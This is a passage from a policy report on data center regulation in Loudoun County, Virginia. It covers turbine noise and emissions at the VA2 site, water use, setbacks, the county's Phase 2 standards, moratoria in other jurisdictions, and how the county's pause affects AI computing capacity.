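Vantage invited residents to discuss the project at a local brewery in October 2022. Pirio told Murph that nobody there knew the data center would run on gas turbines. The company applied for a state air permit the following March, listing eight turbines and 42 diesel generators.

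The county's zoning definition of a data center included "associated utility infrastructure," which allowed Vantage to put a gas-turbine power plant on the site, according to Development Docket's *Sterling, Va. residents press Loudoun County over gas-turbine data center* (2026), a summary of local reporting. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution* points out that VA2 needed only a minor source air permit from the state, which requires no public notice or hearing.

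County officials had an earlier chance to notice the turbines. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), the state's air regulator, received a site suitability form from Loudoun in March 2023 and a local government certification dated that July, according to its *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). It isn't clear how much the officials who handled those forms knew about the turbines. DEQ issued the permit on September 15, 2023, and the turbines began normal operation on April 1, 2024.

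Pirio remembers the loud noise starting in early 2025 as a high-pitched whine, followed by a lower sound. The delay of several months may mean that Vantage ran more turbines as it filled the building with computers. Members of the nearby Trailside homeowners association told the county that the noise was "intolerable" and audible inside their homes at all hours. Residents have also reported gas fumes, black smoke, dry eyes and headaches.

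Vantage calls the turbines a temporary source of power until the grid has enough capacity. In April 2026, Mark Freeman, a marketing executive at the company, said it had tried to reduce the noise by upgrading the louvers on the turbine exhausts, moving and improving the sound panels along the screening walls, and installing thicker soundproofing. These measures may have helped, but Koran Saines, the supervisor for Sterling, was still calling the situation "unbearable" in November.

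On July 16, the turbines failed, and the backup diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours. Pirio measured 60 decibels at his property line, 5 above the county's nighttime limit, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. That would be about three times the permitted sound energy, but an official would need to confirm his reading. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the air dangerous, and Pirio left to stay with his daughter in Vienna because, he said, "it was hurting my lungs."

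DEQ director Michael Rolband responded to Pirio's complaint by saying the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" during such an emergency. Saines said he would ask the Board to direct staff to look for ways to regulate backup generators. Pirio planned to take a noise complaint to the county magistrate.

Under the arrangement that preceded the Golden Substation vote, Dominion would connect the campus to the grid in about two years and Vantage would dismantle the turbines. Opponents urged the Board not to tie its approval to promised relief for Vantage's neighbors, All Virginia News reported. They had reason to be careful, because DEQ notes that the connection depends on Dominion's schedule for transmission lines, and Dominion has missed its dates in Loudoun before. The diesel generators would presumably stay, since data centers on the grid also need backup power.

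### What comes out of the generators and turbines

Diesel engines and gas turbines both release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and fine particles known as PM2.5, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. VA2's turbines have catalysts that remove much of the nitrogen oxides. DEQ estimated the site's emissions for 2025, its first full calendar year of turbine power:

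| Pollutant (tons) | Turbines | Diesel generators | Total | Permit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine particles** | 38.4 | 0.5 | 38.9 | 56.5 |
| **Nitrogen oxides** | 27.0 | 17.7 | 44.7 | 95.0 |
| **Carbon monoxide** | 13.3 | 7.0 | 20.3 | 41.8 |

On average, between five and six of the eight turbines were running. The backup generators ran only for emergencies and tests, yet they produced 40% of the nitrogen oxides. They are therefore a reasonable target for new rules, even at data centers that rarely use them.

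The turbines also ran for a combined 637 hours without working pollution controls. Those hours were just over 1% of their running time but accounted for about 7% of their nitrogen oxides and 15% of their carbon monoxide.

DEQ calculated these totals from running hours and emission rates. For nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, it used rates measured in a September 2024 test, which were well below the permit limits. The test did not cover fine particles. For those, DEQ used the highest rate the permit allows, so actual emissions may be lower than 38.9 tons.

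### The dispute over health effects

A February 2026 study for the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated that VA2's emissions could cause significant illness and economic harm. The council warned in *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* (2026) that the combined pollution could degrade Virginia's air for decades if other data centers also ran on gas turbines.

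DEQ responded in April that the study overstated the health effects at least tenfold. The study assumed that VA2 would emit as much as its permit allowed all year, but actual emissions were about half that. It also used a simplified model of how pollution spreads. For a proposed power plant in Chesterfield, DEQ found that this model predicted at least five times as much additional particle pollution as the model regulators prefer.

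DEQ was right that a study of actual harm should use actual emissions, but its tenfold figure is less reliable than it looks. VA2's particle emissions were 69% of the permitted amount, not half, so the same arithmetic gives a factor of about seven for particles released directly. The comparison of models came from one location near a different plant. The study calculated its health costs with a separate tool, which DEQ had not compared in the same way.

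DEQ also pointed out that particle levels at the nearest monitor fell in 2024, the year the turbines started. The annual average dropped from 8.2 to 6.4 micrograms per cubic meter, below the federal standard of 9. But wildfire smoke had raised the 2023 figure, and the 2022 average was also 6.4. The monitor shows that the region's air meets the standard, but not how much pollution reaches a house 200 yards from the turbines or what neighbors breathed on July 16.

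The agency acknowledged that it has no expertise in calculating health effects. Most likely, the study's estimates are too high but nobody has measured the closest residents' exposure well enough to dismiss their complaints.

Better data may come from a monitoring project that DEQ began in Loudoun and Prince William on March 2, 2026. Staff place sensors for fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide at several sites for up to six weeks, then move them. Where the sensors detect high levels, DEQ plans to bring in mobile instruments whose readings are accurate enough to compare with federal standards, and then consider permanent monitors. This is a sensible way to find persistent pollution, but it could easily miss a one-day generator incident, because a sensor would have to be nearby at the time.

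The state sets emission limits in air permits, so the county must rely mainly on its power over land use. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy reports that the Board's Transportation and Land Use Committee recommended including emissions rules for diesel generators in Phase 2. The Board could, for example, grant a special exception only if the company uses cleaner engines than VA2's, encloses them, and avoids testing them on days with poor air quality. Batteries could replace generators during short outages, but probably not during a 24-hour one.

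### Drinking water and reclaimed water

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. Loudoun's data centers used nearly 952 million gallons of drinking water in 2025, about three times as much as in 2021, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council. That is about 2.6 million gallons a day, enough for roughly 8,700 households using 300 gallons each.

Data centers' use of drinking water grew faster than their permitted floor area, which a little more than doubled from 2020 to 2025. Operators may have installed computers that produce more heat, or opened more buildings without access to another water supply.

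Data centers also use reclaimed water, which is wastewater treated for uses other than drinking. Loudoun Water has piped it to them through a separate system since 2010. The 952 million gallons don't include reclaimed water, so the industry's total water use is higher. Using reclaimed water reduces demand for drinking water, which helps especially in a drought, but the water that evaporates still doesn't return to the river.

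The Board can consider water use when it decides on a special exception, but a company building by right does not have to justify its plans to it. The Phase 2 outline includes new water policies. A useful one would ask companies to connect to the reclaimed system wherever the pipes reach, and to explain how they would cut back during a drought. The Piedmont Environmental Council suggests people ask the county what drought measures it has and how it would give residents priority.

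Cooling systems that rely on air use less water but often need more electricity and more fans, so a strict water limit could make a data center noisier. The county should therefore write its water and noise standards together.

Concerns about groundwater apply less directly to Loudoun, which lies outside Virginia's eastern coastal plain. A DEQ study released in July 2026 found that evaporative data centers were unlikely to have a reliable groundwater supply on that plain, as Barrett summarizes. The study also recommends that developers look at reusing water before they pump groundwater, which supports the county's existing practice of water reuse.

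### Height, distance and screening

Residents also object to the size of the buildings and how close they stand to homes. Loudoun's existing standards cover façades and other site features, and in 2023 the county required data centers to be at least 200 feet from homes. The county will review building heights, landscaping, buffers and screening in Phase 2.

By comparison, Fairfax County in 2024 required data centers to be at least 200 feet from residential property lines and equipment such as generators to be at least 300 feet away, according to Data Center Frontier's *Northern Virginia's Fairfax County Tightens Data Center Rules*. The adopted text from Fairfax County (2024) allows equipment to be closer if the main building stands between it and the homes. It also requires a noise study before staff approve the site plan and another check after construction.

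In December 2025, Fairfax County added requirements for larger setbacks, stronger screening and noise studies for substations near homes (Fairfax County, *Board of Supervisors Approves Electrical Substation Zoning Amendment*, 2025). The county still allows substations by right in industrial areas. Loudoun's Board can already refuse most substations, but it could adopt Fairfax's measurable standards.

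Greater distance makes a building look smaller and its equipment sound quieter. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a generator from 300 to 600 feet away would make it seem about a third quieter.

VA2 shows the limits of relying on setbacks. Pirio's house is about 600 feet from it, farther than Fairfax's rules require and beyond the 500-foot line Loudoun used for its exempted projects. A larger setback for ordinary data centers might not have prevented his complaint, because this data center had a power plant beside it.

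Walls have a similar weakness, because low sounds bend around them. They can hide equipment and block a high-pitched whine, but a 55-hertz sound wave is about 20 feet long, so a wall of that height would do little to stop it. Height limits can help if they keep rooftop fans low enough for a parapet to shield the neighbors, but the parapet would also block mainly higher-pitched sound.

### What Phase 2 is supposed to change

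In 2021, Briskman proposed redrawing the map of where data centers could go, and in 2022 began the effort to rewrite the rules for them, according to w.media. Under the project plan for Phase 2, which the Board approved on September 16, 2025, staff are rewriting the text of the Comprehensive Plan and the Zoning Ordinance but not changing the map.

The plan covers noise, lighting, building height, site design, buffers, parking, substations, on-site power and energy storage. Clifton reported that project manager Abdul Jaffari told supervisors staff would consider whether to handle each problem through policy, zoning rules, conditions on individual projects or some combination. Only a zoning rule would bind every applicant. The Board can tailor conditions to each site, but neighbors have to rely on it to ask for them each time.

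In the September vote, supervisors also directed staff to add a policy against data centers in the Transition Policy Area, except in two types of industrial area. The Transition Policy Area separates the suburban east from the rural west. Supervisor Laura TeKrony said an earlier county study of land south of Route 50 would have enabled 56 million square feet of data centers, more than the whole county has now. County attorney Leo Rogers advised that the Board would have a justifiable basis for rejecting an application in that area even before staff finished Phase 2.

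In November 2026, All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026) described the framework that staff had presented:

- **Comprehensive Plan:** new guidance on site layout, building design, screening, water, energy and noise, along with siting and buffering for substations.
- **Zoning Ordinance:** new definitions and standards for data centers and substations, and changes to what companies must submit with a special exception application.

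Staff acknowledged that the existing zoning rules have limited power over some low-frequency sounds, which is progress from the earlier worry about competitiveness. But the framework, as described, lists subjects without setting decibel limits, distances or maximum heights. It puts the noise policies in the Comprehensive Plan, where they would not be binding unless staff also write enforceable limits into the ordinance or the Board adds them to special exceptions.

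On-site power may be the hardest part to settle. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy says staff have proposed "enablement" of on-site generation, while the Piedmont Environmental Council wants limits on it. The county could do both by allowing batteries and solar panels but requiring separate approval for gas plants. At VA2, that requirement would have put the turbines before the public at the start, and it would probably have made more difference than a larger setback.

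### Why the new standards moved to 2027

The original schedule called for public outreach and hearings throughout 2026 and a Board vote in December. But in August 2026 staff were still preparing the draft text, and they scheduled the open houses for September 28 and 30. The Planning Commission is due to consider the draft in February 2027, and the county expects to finish in the spring. The delay began before the Board adopted the pause.

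The new schedule leaves little room for delay. If the Planning Commission started in mid-February and used the full 100 days that state law allows, it would finish in late May. The Board took almost five weeks to vote on Phase 1 after its public hearing. At the same pace, it would adopt Phase 2 around the end of June, slightly after the spring target but 11 weeks before the pause ends.

A serious disagreement over noise limits or on-site power could use up those weeks. Phase 1 mainly changed who decides, yet the Planning Commission reviewed it at length and recommended against it. Phase 2 has many more technical details for companies and residents to contest. If the schedule slips, the Board would do better to adopt the noise and on-site power standards before those for parking and building materials.

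### What can change at existing data centers

The Loudoun County page on Phase 2 says the county wants to reduce harm "without unduly burdening existing data centers." The new standards will therefore reach far fewer problems at existing buildings than at new ones:

| Problem | What the county could require of a new data center | What could help at an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| **Low hum** | Octave-band limits and sound tests after opening | A stricter noise ordinance for all buildings |
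| **Diesel generators** | Cleaner engines, enclosures and limits on testing | State action or voluntary upgrades |
| **Gas turbines** | Separate approval for on-site power | A grid connection |
| **Drinking water** | Use of reclaimed water where pipes reach | An extension of the reclaimed system |
| **Height and distance** | Lower buildings and larger setbacks | Almost nothing, unless the owner rebuilds |

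Noise rules are the most promising of these standards for people who already live beside a data center. A county can change its noise ordinance without changing what a landowner may build, and companies can often meet a lower limit by adding silencers or replacing fans. Prince William County removed a nighttime exemption for commercial cooling equipment, initially for one year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William County officials seek to amend noise regulations for data centers*. Loudoun could make a similar change alongside Phase 2 if it has clear authority to regulate low-frequency sound.

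TeKrony wanted the noise analysis to cover only data centers, not the entire county. A narrow rule would avoid accidentally covering farms and restaurants. But if the Board puts the rule only in the special exception standards, it won't help anyone in Sterling.

Existing buildings can also come under the new standards when their owners seek the Board's approval for something. For example, a company that needs a special exception to expand might agree to quiet its old equipment in return. The exempted projects are less likely to face such conditions because most are going through administrative review. How the Board treats pending applications when it adopts Phase 2 will determine whether these projects must meet the new zoning standards.

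Residents who can't wait for the county could sue. Emma Dietz, a lawyer who has brought such cases in New York, told Murph that neighbors can claim private nuisance when constant noise stops them from sleeping or using their yards. They can also claim negligence if an operator fails to take reasonable care. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and a company would point to its record of complying with the county's noise limit. But a court could consider the hum, including the low frequencies that dBA readings mostly leave out.

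## Pauses in other places and the effect on where data centers are built

Hundreds of American localities have paused or banned data centers, but these measures have so far delayed only a small part of planned capacity. Many of the moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build, and others, like Loudoun's, don't apply to approved projects. State governments can delay more capacity, because many projects need a state permit to open.

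### How many localities have acted

In the latest national count, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported on October 7 that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had either passed a moratorium or banned data centers within their boundaries. The total therefore includes permanent bans, and a rural county with no proposals adds as much to it as a major hub.

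Other counts are much lower. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted more than 300 temporary and permanent measures since 2023, most of them adopted in 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and South. If both counts use the same definition, localities adopted about two measures a day between the end of June and early October. But the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found only 54 local moratoria in a report released on July 29, according to S&P Global (2026). The center must have used a narrower definition or a less complete list, since the total was rising at the time.

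By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Some governments now act before any company has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). The number of moratoria is therefore a poor guide to how many data centers they stop.

### What nearby counties adopted

Virginia localities were late to adopt moratoriums. *Virginia Moratoria* (2026), an inventory current to April, lists only one in the state, in Fluvanna County. By the end of July, Venable had also reported pauses in Chesapeake, which combined a pause on applications with changes to its comprehensive plan, and Front Royal, which adopted a moratorium in June. Both measures face the same legal doubts as Loudoun's.

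Maryland counties have more freedom than Virginia counties. Under home rule, a county can generally pass laws on local matters without a state statute authorizing each one, so a Maryland council has much less reason to limit a moratorium to its own decisions.

| Place | Legal basis | What it covers | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loudoun, Va.** | The Board's control over its own decisions | Legislative applications for data centers and substations, with possible exceptions for grid reliability | 12 months, to September 2027 |
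| **Fluvanna, Va.** | Board motion, followed by a zoning amendment | New data center applications | 4½ months; ended in January 2026 |
| **Prince William, Va.** | Zoning amendment | New data centers, except projects already under way | Permanent, from September 2026 |
| **Montgomery, Md.** | County law and zoning amendment | Data centers of at least 25 megawatts that have no building permit | 18 months, from July 2026 |
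| **Prince George's, Md.** | Council resolution | Hyperscale data centers | Two years, from July 2026 |
| **Anne Arundel, Md.** | Council vote | Data centers, except expansions of existing ones | 15 months, from September 2026 |
| **New York State** | Governor's executive order | State environmental permits for projects of at least 50 megawatts | From July 2026 |

Loudoun's pause has no size threshold, unlike Montgomery's moratorium and New York's order. At the power use estimated earlier, a building of average size for Loudoun would need about 24 to 41 megawatts. Montgomery's moratorium would cover most such buildings, while New York's order would miss them unless they belonged to a larger project. Montgomery also adds together the demand of a group of facilities, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a campus into small buildings.

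Fluvanna is the best example of a pause that ended as planned. Data centers were allowed by right in two of the county's industrial districts when its supervisors stopped taking applications on September 17, 2025. The supervisors told staff to write an amendment requiring special use permits, which work much like Loudoun's special exceptions, and the amendment replaced the moratorium about four and a half months later. But Fluvanna only had to change who decides whether a data center is approved, which Loudoun did in March 2025. Loudoun is using its pause for the much harder job of writing detailed technical standards.

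In Maryland, several pauses have grown longer. Montgomery County's executive ordered a six-month moratorium in June. In the July 15 memo *Data Center Legislation*, council members Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) told their colleagues that the county needed more time. They proposed a zoning amendment, which they called a "bridge" to permanent rules, to define hyperscale data centers and prohibit them in every zone. Later that month, the council unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium and a temporary zoning prohibition.

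Baltimore County's council extended its moratorium by a year in September (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). The proposed end date was the end of 2027 (CBS News, *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*). Prince George's County replaced a shorter pause with a two-year moratorium, which is meant to give council members more time to decide how to handle data center projects, according to WTOP News' *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026).

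The two-year length in Prince George's was a compromise. Council chair Krystal Oriadha wanted a full ban (Azha, *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*). Oriadha said a plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a data center campus had "awakened everyone." Anne Arundel also chose a moratorium over a ban (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). By September, Harford was the only Maryland county with a permanent ban (Bansil, 2026, *How 2 political outsiders led the push for Maryland’s first data center ban*).

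These extensions are a warning for Loudoun, where Phase 2 is already behind schedule. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, publish information and work with companies and residents. Loudoun at least has a draft and a schedule. Extending its pause would also be legally riskier for Loudoun than for a Maryland county, because a court might be less willing to accept a second year.

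If the current dates hold, Loudoun will accept applications again before the Maryland counties of Montgomery, Prince George's, Anne Arundel and Baltimore do. A company that wants to stay near Washington may find it quicker to wait for Loudoun than to build in Maryland.

### Prince William's alternative

Prince William County, Loudoun's southern neighbor, ended by-right approval without a moratorium. Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that the county's supervisors voted unanimously on September 22, 2026, to change the zoning ordinance. The county had created a Data Center Opportunity Zone in 2016, where companies could build without special permission. The amendment shrinks the zone and generally requires a special use permit for new data centers outside it. It doesn't affect data centers that are already built, under construction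 or operating under an existing site plan.

Under the June draft in Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Initiate a Zoning Text Amendment to the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay* (2026), data centers in the zone would stay by-right only if they qualified in one of several ways, such as having an approved site plan and having spent substantial sums in reliance on it. This would in effect limit the zone to projects already under way.

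The draft also included a grace period. A company could keep by-right treatment if the county accepted its site plan or other application for initial review within 90 days of the amendment's adoption. The company would also have to take on extensive obligations or spend substantial sums pursuing approval. If the supervisors kept that provision in September, the deadline is December 21, 2026.

Under Prince William County's draft rules, a company that owned land in the opportunity zone in October 2026 could file a site plan by December 21 and build without a public hearing. If it missed that deadline, it could apply for a special use permit the next day. A company with similar land in Loudoun can't apply until September 2027. Prince William is therefore more open to new data centers than Loudoun for now, even though its supervisors have become much more skeptical of them.

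Amending the zoning ordinance gives Prince William a stronger legal position than a moratorium would. Because the amendment doesn't expire, the county won't face a wave of postponed applications at the end of it. The process was also fairly quick. Supervisors started the final version on June 9 and adopted it 15 weeks later, while Loudoun's Phase 1 took about 13 months. However, Prince William's supervisors had begun and abandoned an earlier version in the spring.

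Prince William's supervisors must keep deciding individual projects while they work out what they want, and each refusal could bring a lawsuit like the two that companies have filed against Loudoun. The grace period could also prompt a rush of applications under the old rules. Loudoun discouraged such a rush by backdating its pause.

Prince William County's supervisors have refused large projects without a moratorium. In July they turned down the Dulles South campus, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). On the night they ended by-right approval, they also rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road. Dominion argued that such projects were essential for homes, schools and hospitals as well as data centers.

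Loudoun had already ended by-right approval 18 months before its pause, so it could not have done this instead. Its alternative was to keep deciding applications one at a time until Phase 2 was ready.

### What states and the federal government can do

A county controls land use, but a state can withhold other permits that a data center needs. On July 14, New York governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which paused environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by the cooling company Iceotope. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country. Maine's legislature had passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April.

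Texas and Oregon have since gone further than most local governments could. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality froze permits on September 21, and on October 9 Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits through July 1, 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls a long Texas freeze the biggest single risk to its forecast of American construction. SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide close to 30% of the data center capacity the country adds in 2028, or about 18 gigawatts.

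The Texas freeze could be short. The state's grid operator plans to finish an audit of power requests by December 10, after which the governor could reopen permitting. Some projects could manage a delay of a few months, but a freeze lasting most of a year would be much more serious.

The Trump administration wants more data centers, but localities still control their own zoning and have adopted moratoria anyway. A county may not be able to stop the federal government from building its own data centers, however. Anne Arundel County is home to the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command, and Gellman (2026), in *Can the county home to the NSA and US Cyber Command ban data centers?*, pointed out that a county ban wouldn't mean an end to federal data centers there.

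Federal regulators also oversee transmission costs and the wholesale power market, so a county's residents can pay higher electricity rates because of data centers in neighboring counties even if their own county allows none. Oriadha told Azha that this was happening to Prince George's residents, and called for national rules "because the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in." Virginia and Maryland share the PJM grid. If a data center moves from Loudoun to another PJM county, its noise and diesel exhaust move too, but it still adds to demand on the same grid.

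### How much capacity the moratoria delay

The best available estimate of the delayed capacity comes from SemiAnalysis, which checks each project against the moratorium where it is located. In September it found that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with local restrictions, but only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. By mid-October the figures were about 21 gigawatts and 2.3 gigawatts, with the delayed capacity belonging to three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate leaves out the Texas freeze and predates Loudoun's vote.

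A moratorium can miss a project in several ways:

- **It covers the wrong place.** At least four Indiana counties had adopted moratoria by April 2026, but none had any data centers, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Maine's statewide ban would have covered less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.
- **It covers the wrong permit.** Loudoun's pause doesn't affect a company that needs only a site plan.
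- **It ends too soon.** A company that wouldn't have applied until late 2027 loses nothing from a pause that ends that September.

SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and technology companies, and its numbers are judgments about what would have happened without a moratorium. Its estimate is still more useful than a count of laws, because SemiAnalysis considers which permits each project needs. The increase from 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts in about a month suggests the effect is growing, though from a low level.

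Other problems delay far more capacity than local moratoria do. SemiAnalysis expects about 38 gigawatts of data centers to open in 2027, but the data firm SynMax expects only the low 20s, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. SynMax's forecast is lower partly because about 20 gigawatts of the projects that another firm expected in 2027 had not started clearing land by August 4, and a typical project takes about 18 months from that point. The gap between the forecasts is roughly seven times the capacity that local moratoria are delaying.

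The main obstacle to building data centers is electricity. According to Business Report, proposed projects totaling about 600 gigawatts are still looking for power, compared with 183 gigawatts of projects that have signed agreements with utilities. Some of the equipment that connects power plants to the grid takes more than three years to arrive. Much of the 600 gigawatts will probably never be built, with or without moratoria.

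Local opposition can delay a large project even without a moratorium. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico that would generate its own electricity from gas. State regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then replaced its turbines with fuel cells to cut pollution, but the campus still needed a new pipeline, which ran into problems over state land and historic preservation. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, although Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

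### Do projects move elsewhere?

There is much less evidence that companies respond to moratoria by moving. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoria can lead developers and investors to move projects to places with more predictable rules. The claim is plausible, but his clients would benefit if officials believed it, and the article gives no example of a project that moved.

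Counting withdrawals also wouldn't show whether a pause pushes data centers elsewhere. A company that drops a site in Loudoun and builds in Georgia may have moved because of the pause, or it may have always planned to choose between the two. Maryland is creating a registry that could reveal which developers file duplicate requests in different places, state senator Katie Fry Hester told Azha, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

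The cancellations recorded so far show little about the effect of moratoria. The research firm Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late, and it was tracking nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Those totals cover all causes. SemiAnalysis, a competitor, says Sightline's list leans toward large, speculative announcements, which are the most likely to be delayed. In Northern Virginia, Amazon dropped its Ashburn campus before the Board adopted the pause, and Compass left Prince William County after losing in court.

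It is too early to look for an effect in Northern Virginia's vacancy rates or construction totals, because most of the buildings the pause delays wouldn't have opened until around 2029 or 2030. The first useful sign will probably be the number of companies that withdraw pending applications instead of waiting.

A company that leaves Loudoun will have fewer nearby places to build. Prince William and Fairfax have tightened their rules, and several Maryland counties are closed to large projects. Farther away, Hillsboro, Oregon, the country's second-largest data center market in 2024, approved a moratorium on July 27. Companies are more likely to look to places with plenty of land and power than to a neighboring county.

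### What Loudoun's pause means for AI

The pause should have very little effect on the national supply of computing. The middle case used earlier to estimate lost tax revenue assumes that the pause delays 2 million square feet by a year, which is about 0.24 to 0.41 gigawatts at 120 to 205 watts per square foot. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028 alone, so the delayed capacity equals less than 1% of that year's growth. In the high case, 5 million square feet, it equals at most about 1.6%. The forecast could be too high, but even if it were halved, the middle case would stay below 1.5%.

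Loudoun is less important to future data center growth than its share of existing data centers suggests. Northern Virginia has an estimated quarter of North American capacity, but SemiAnalysis expects 13 other states to provide 70% of the capacity the country adds in 2028. Virginia and the remaining 36 states would provide the other 30%.

AI training is probably the easiest data center work to move elsewhere, because it needs a great deal of power in one place but doesn't have to be close to users. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) credits sites in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana and Georgia with producing GPT-6 and other leading models. Cloud services that constantly exchange data with computers already in Ashburn are harder to move, because distance adds delay. The pause is therefore more likely to inconvenience cloud companies expanding next to their existing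 buildings than to slow the development of new AI models.

A chip shortage could make the effect on AI even smaller. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect companies to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers worldwide in 2027, and suggest that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If chips are scarce but buildings are not, a company that can't open a data center in Loudoun will install the same chips in another one.
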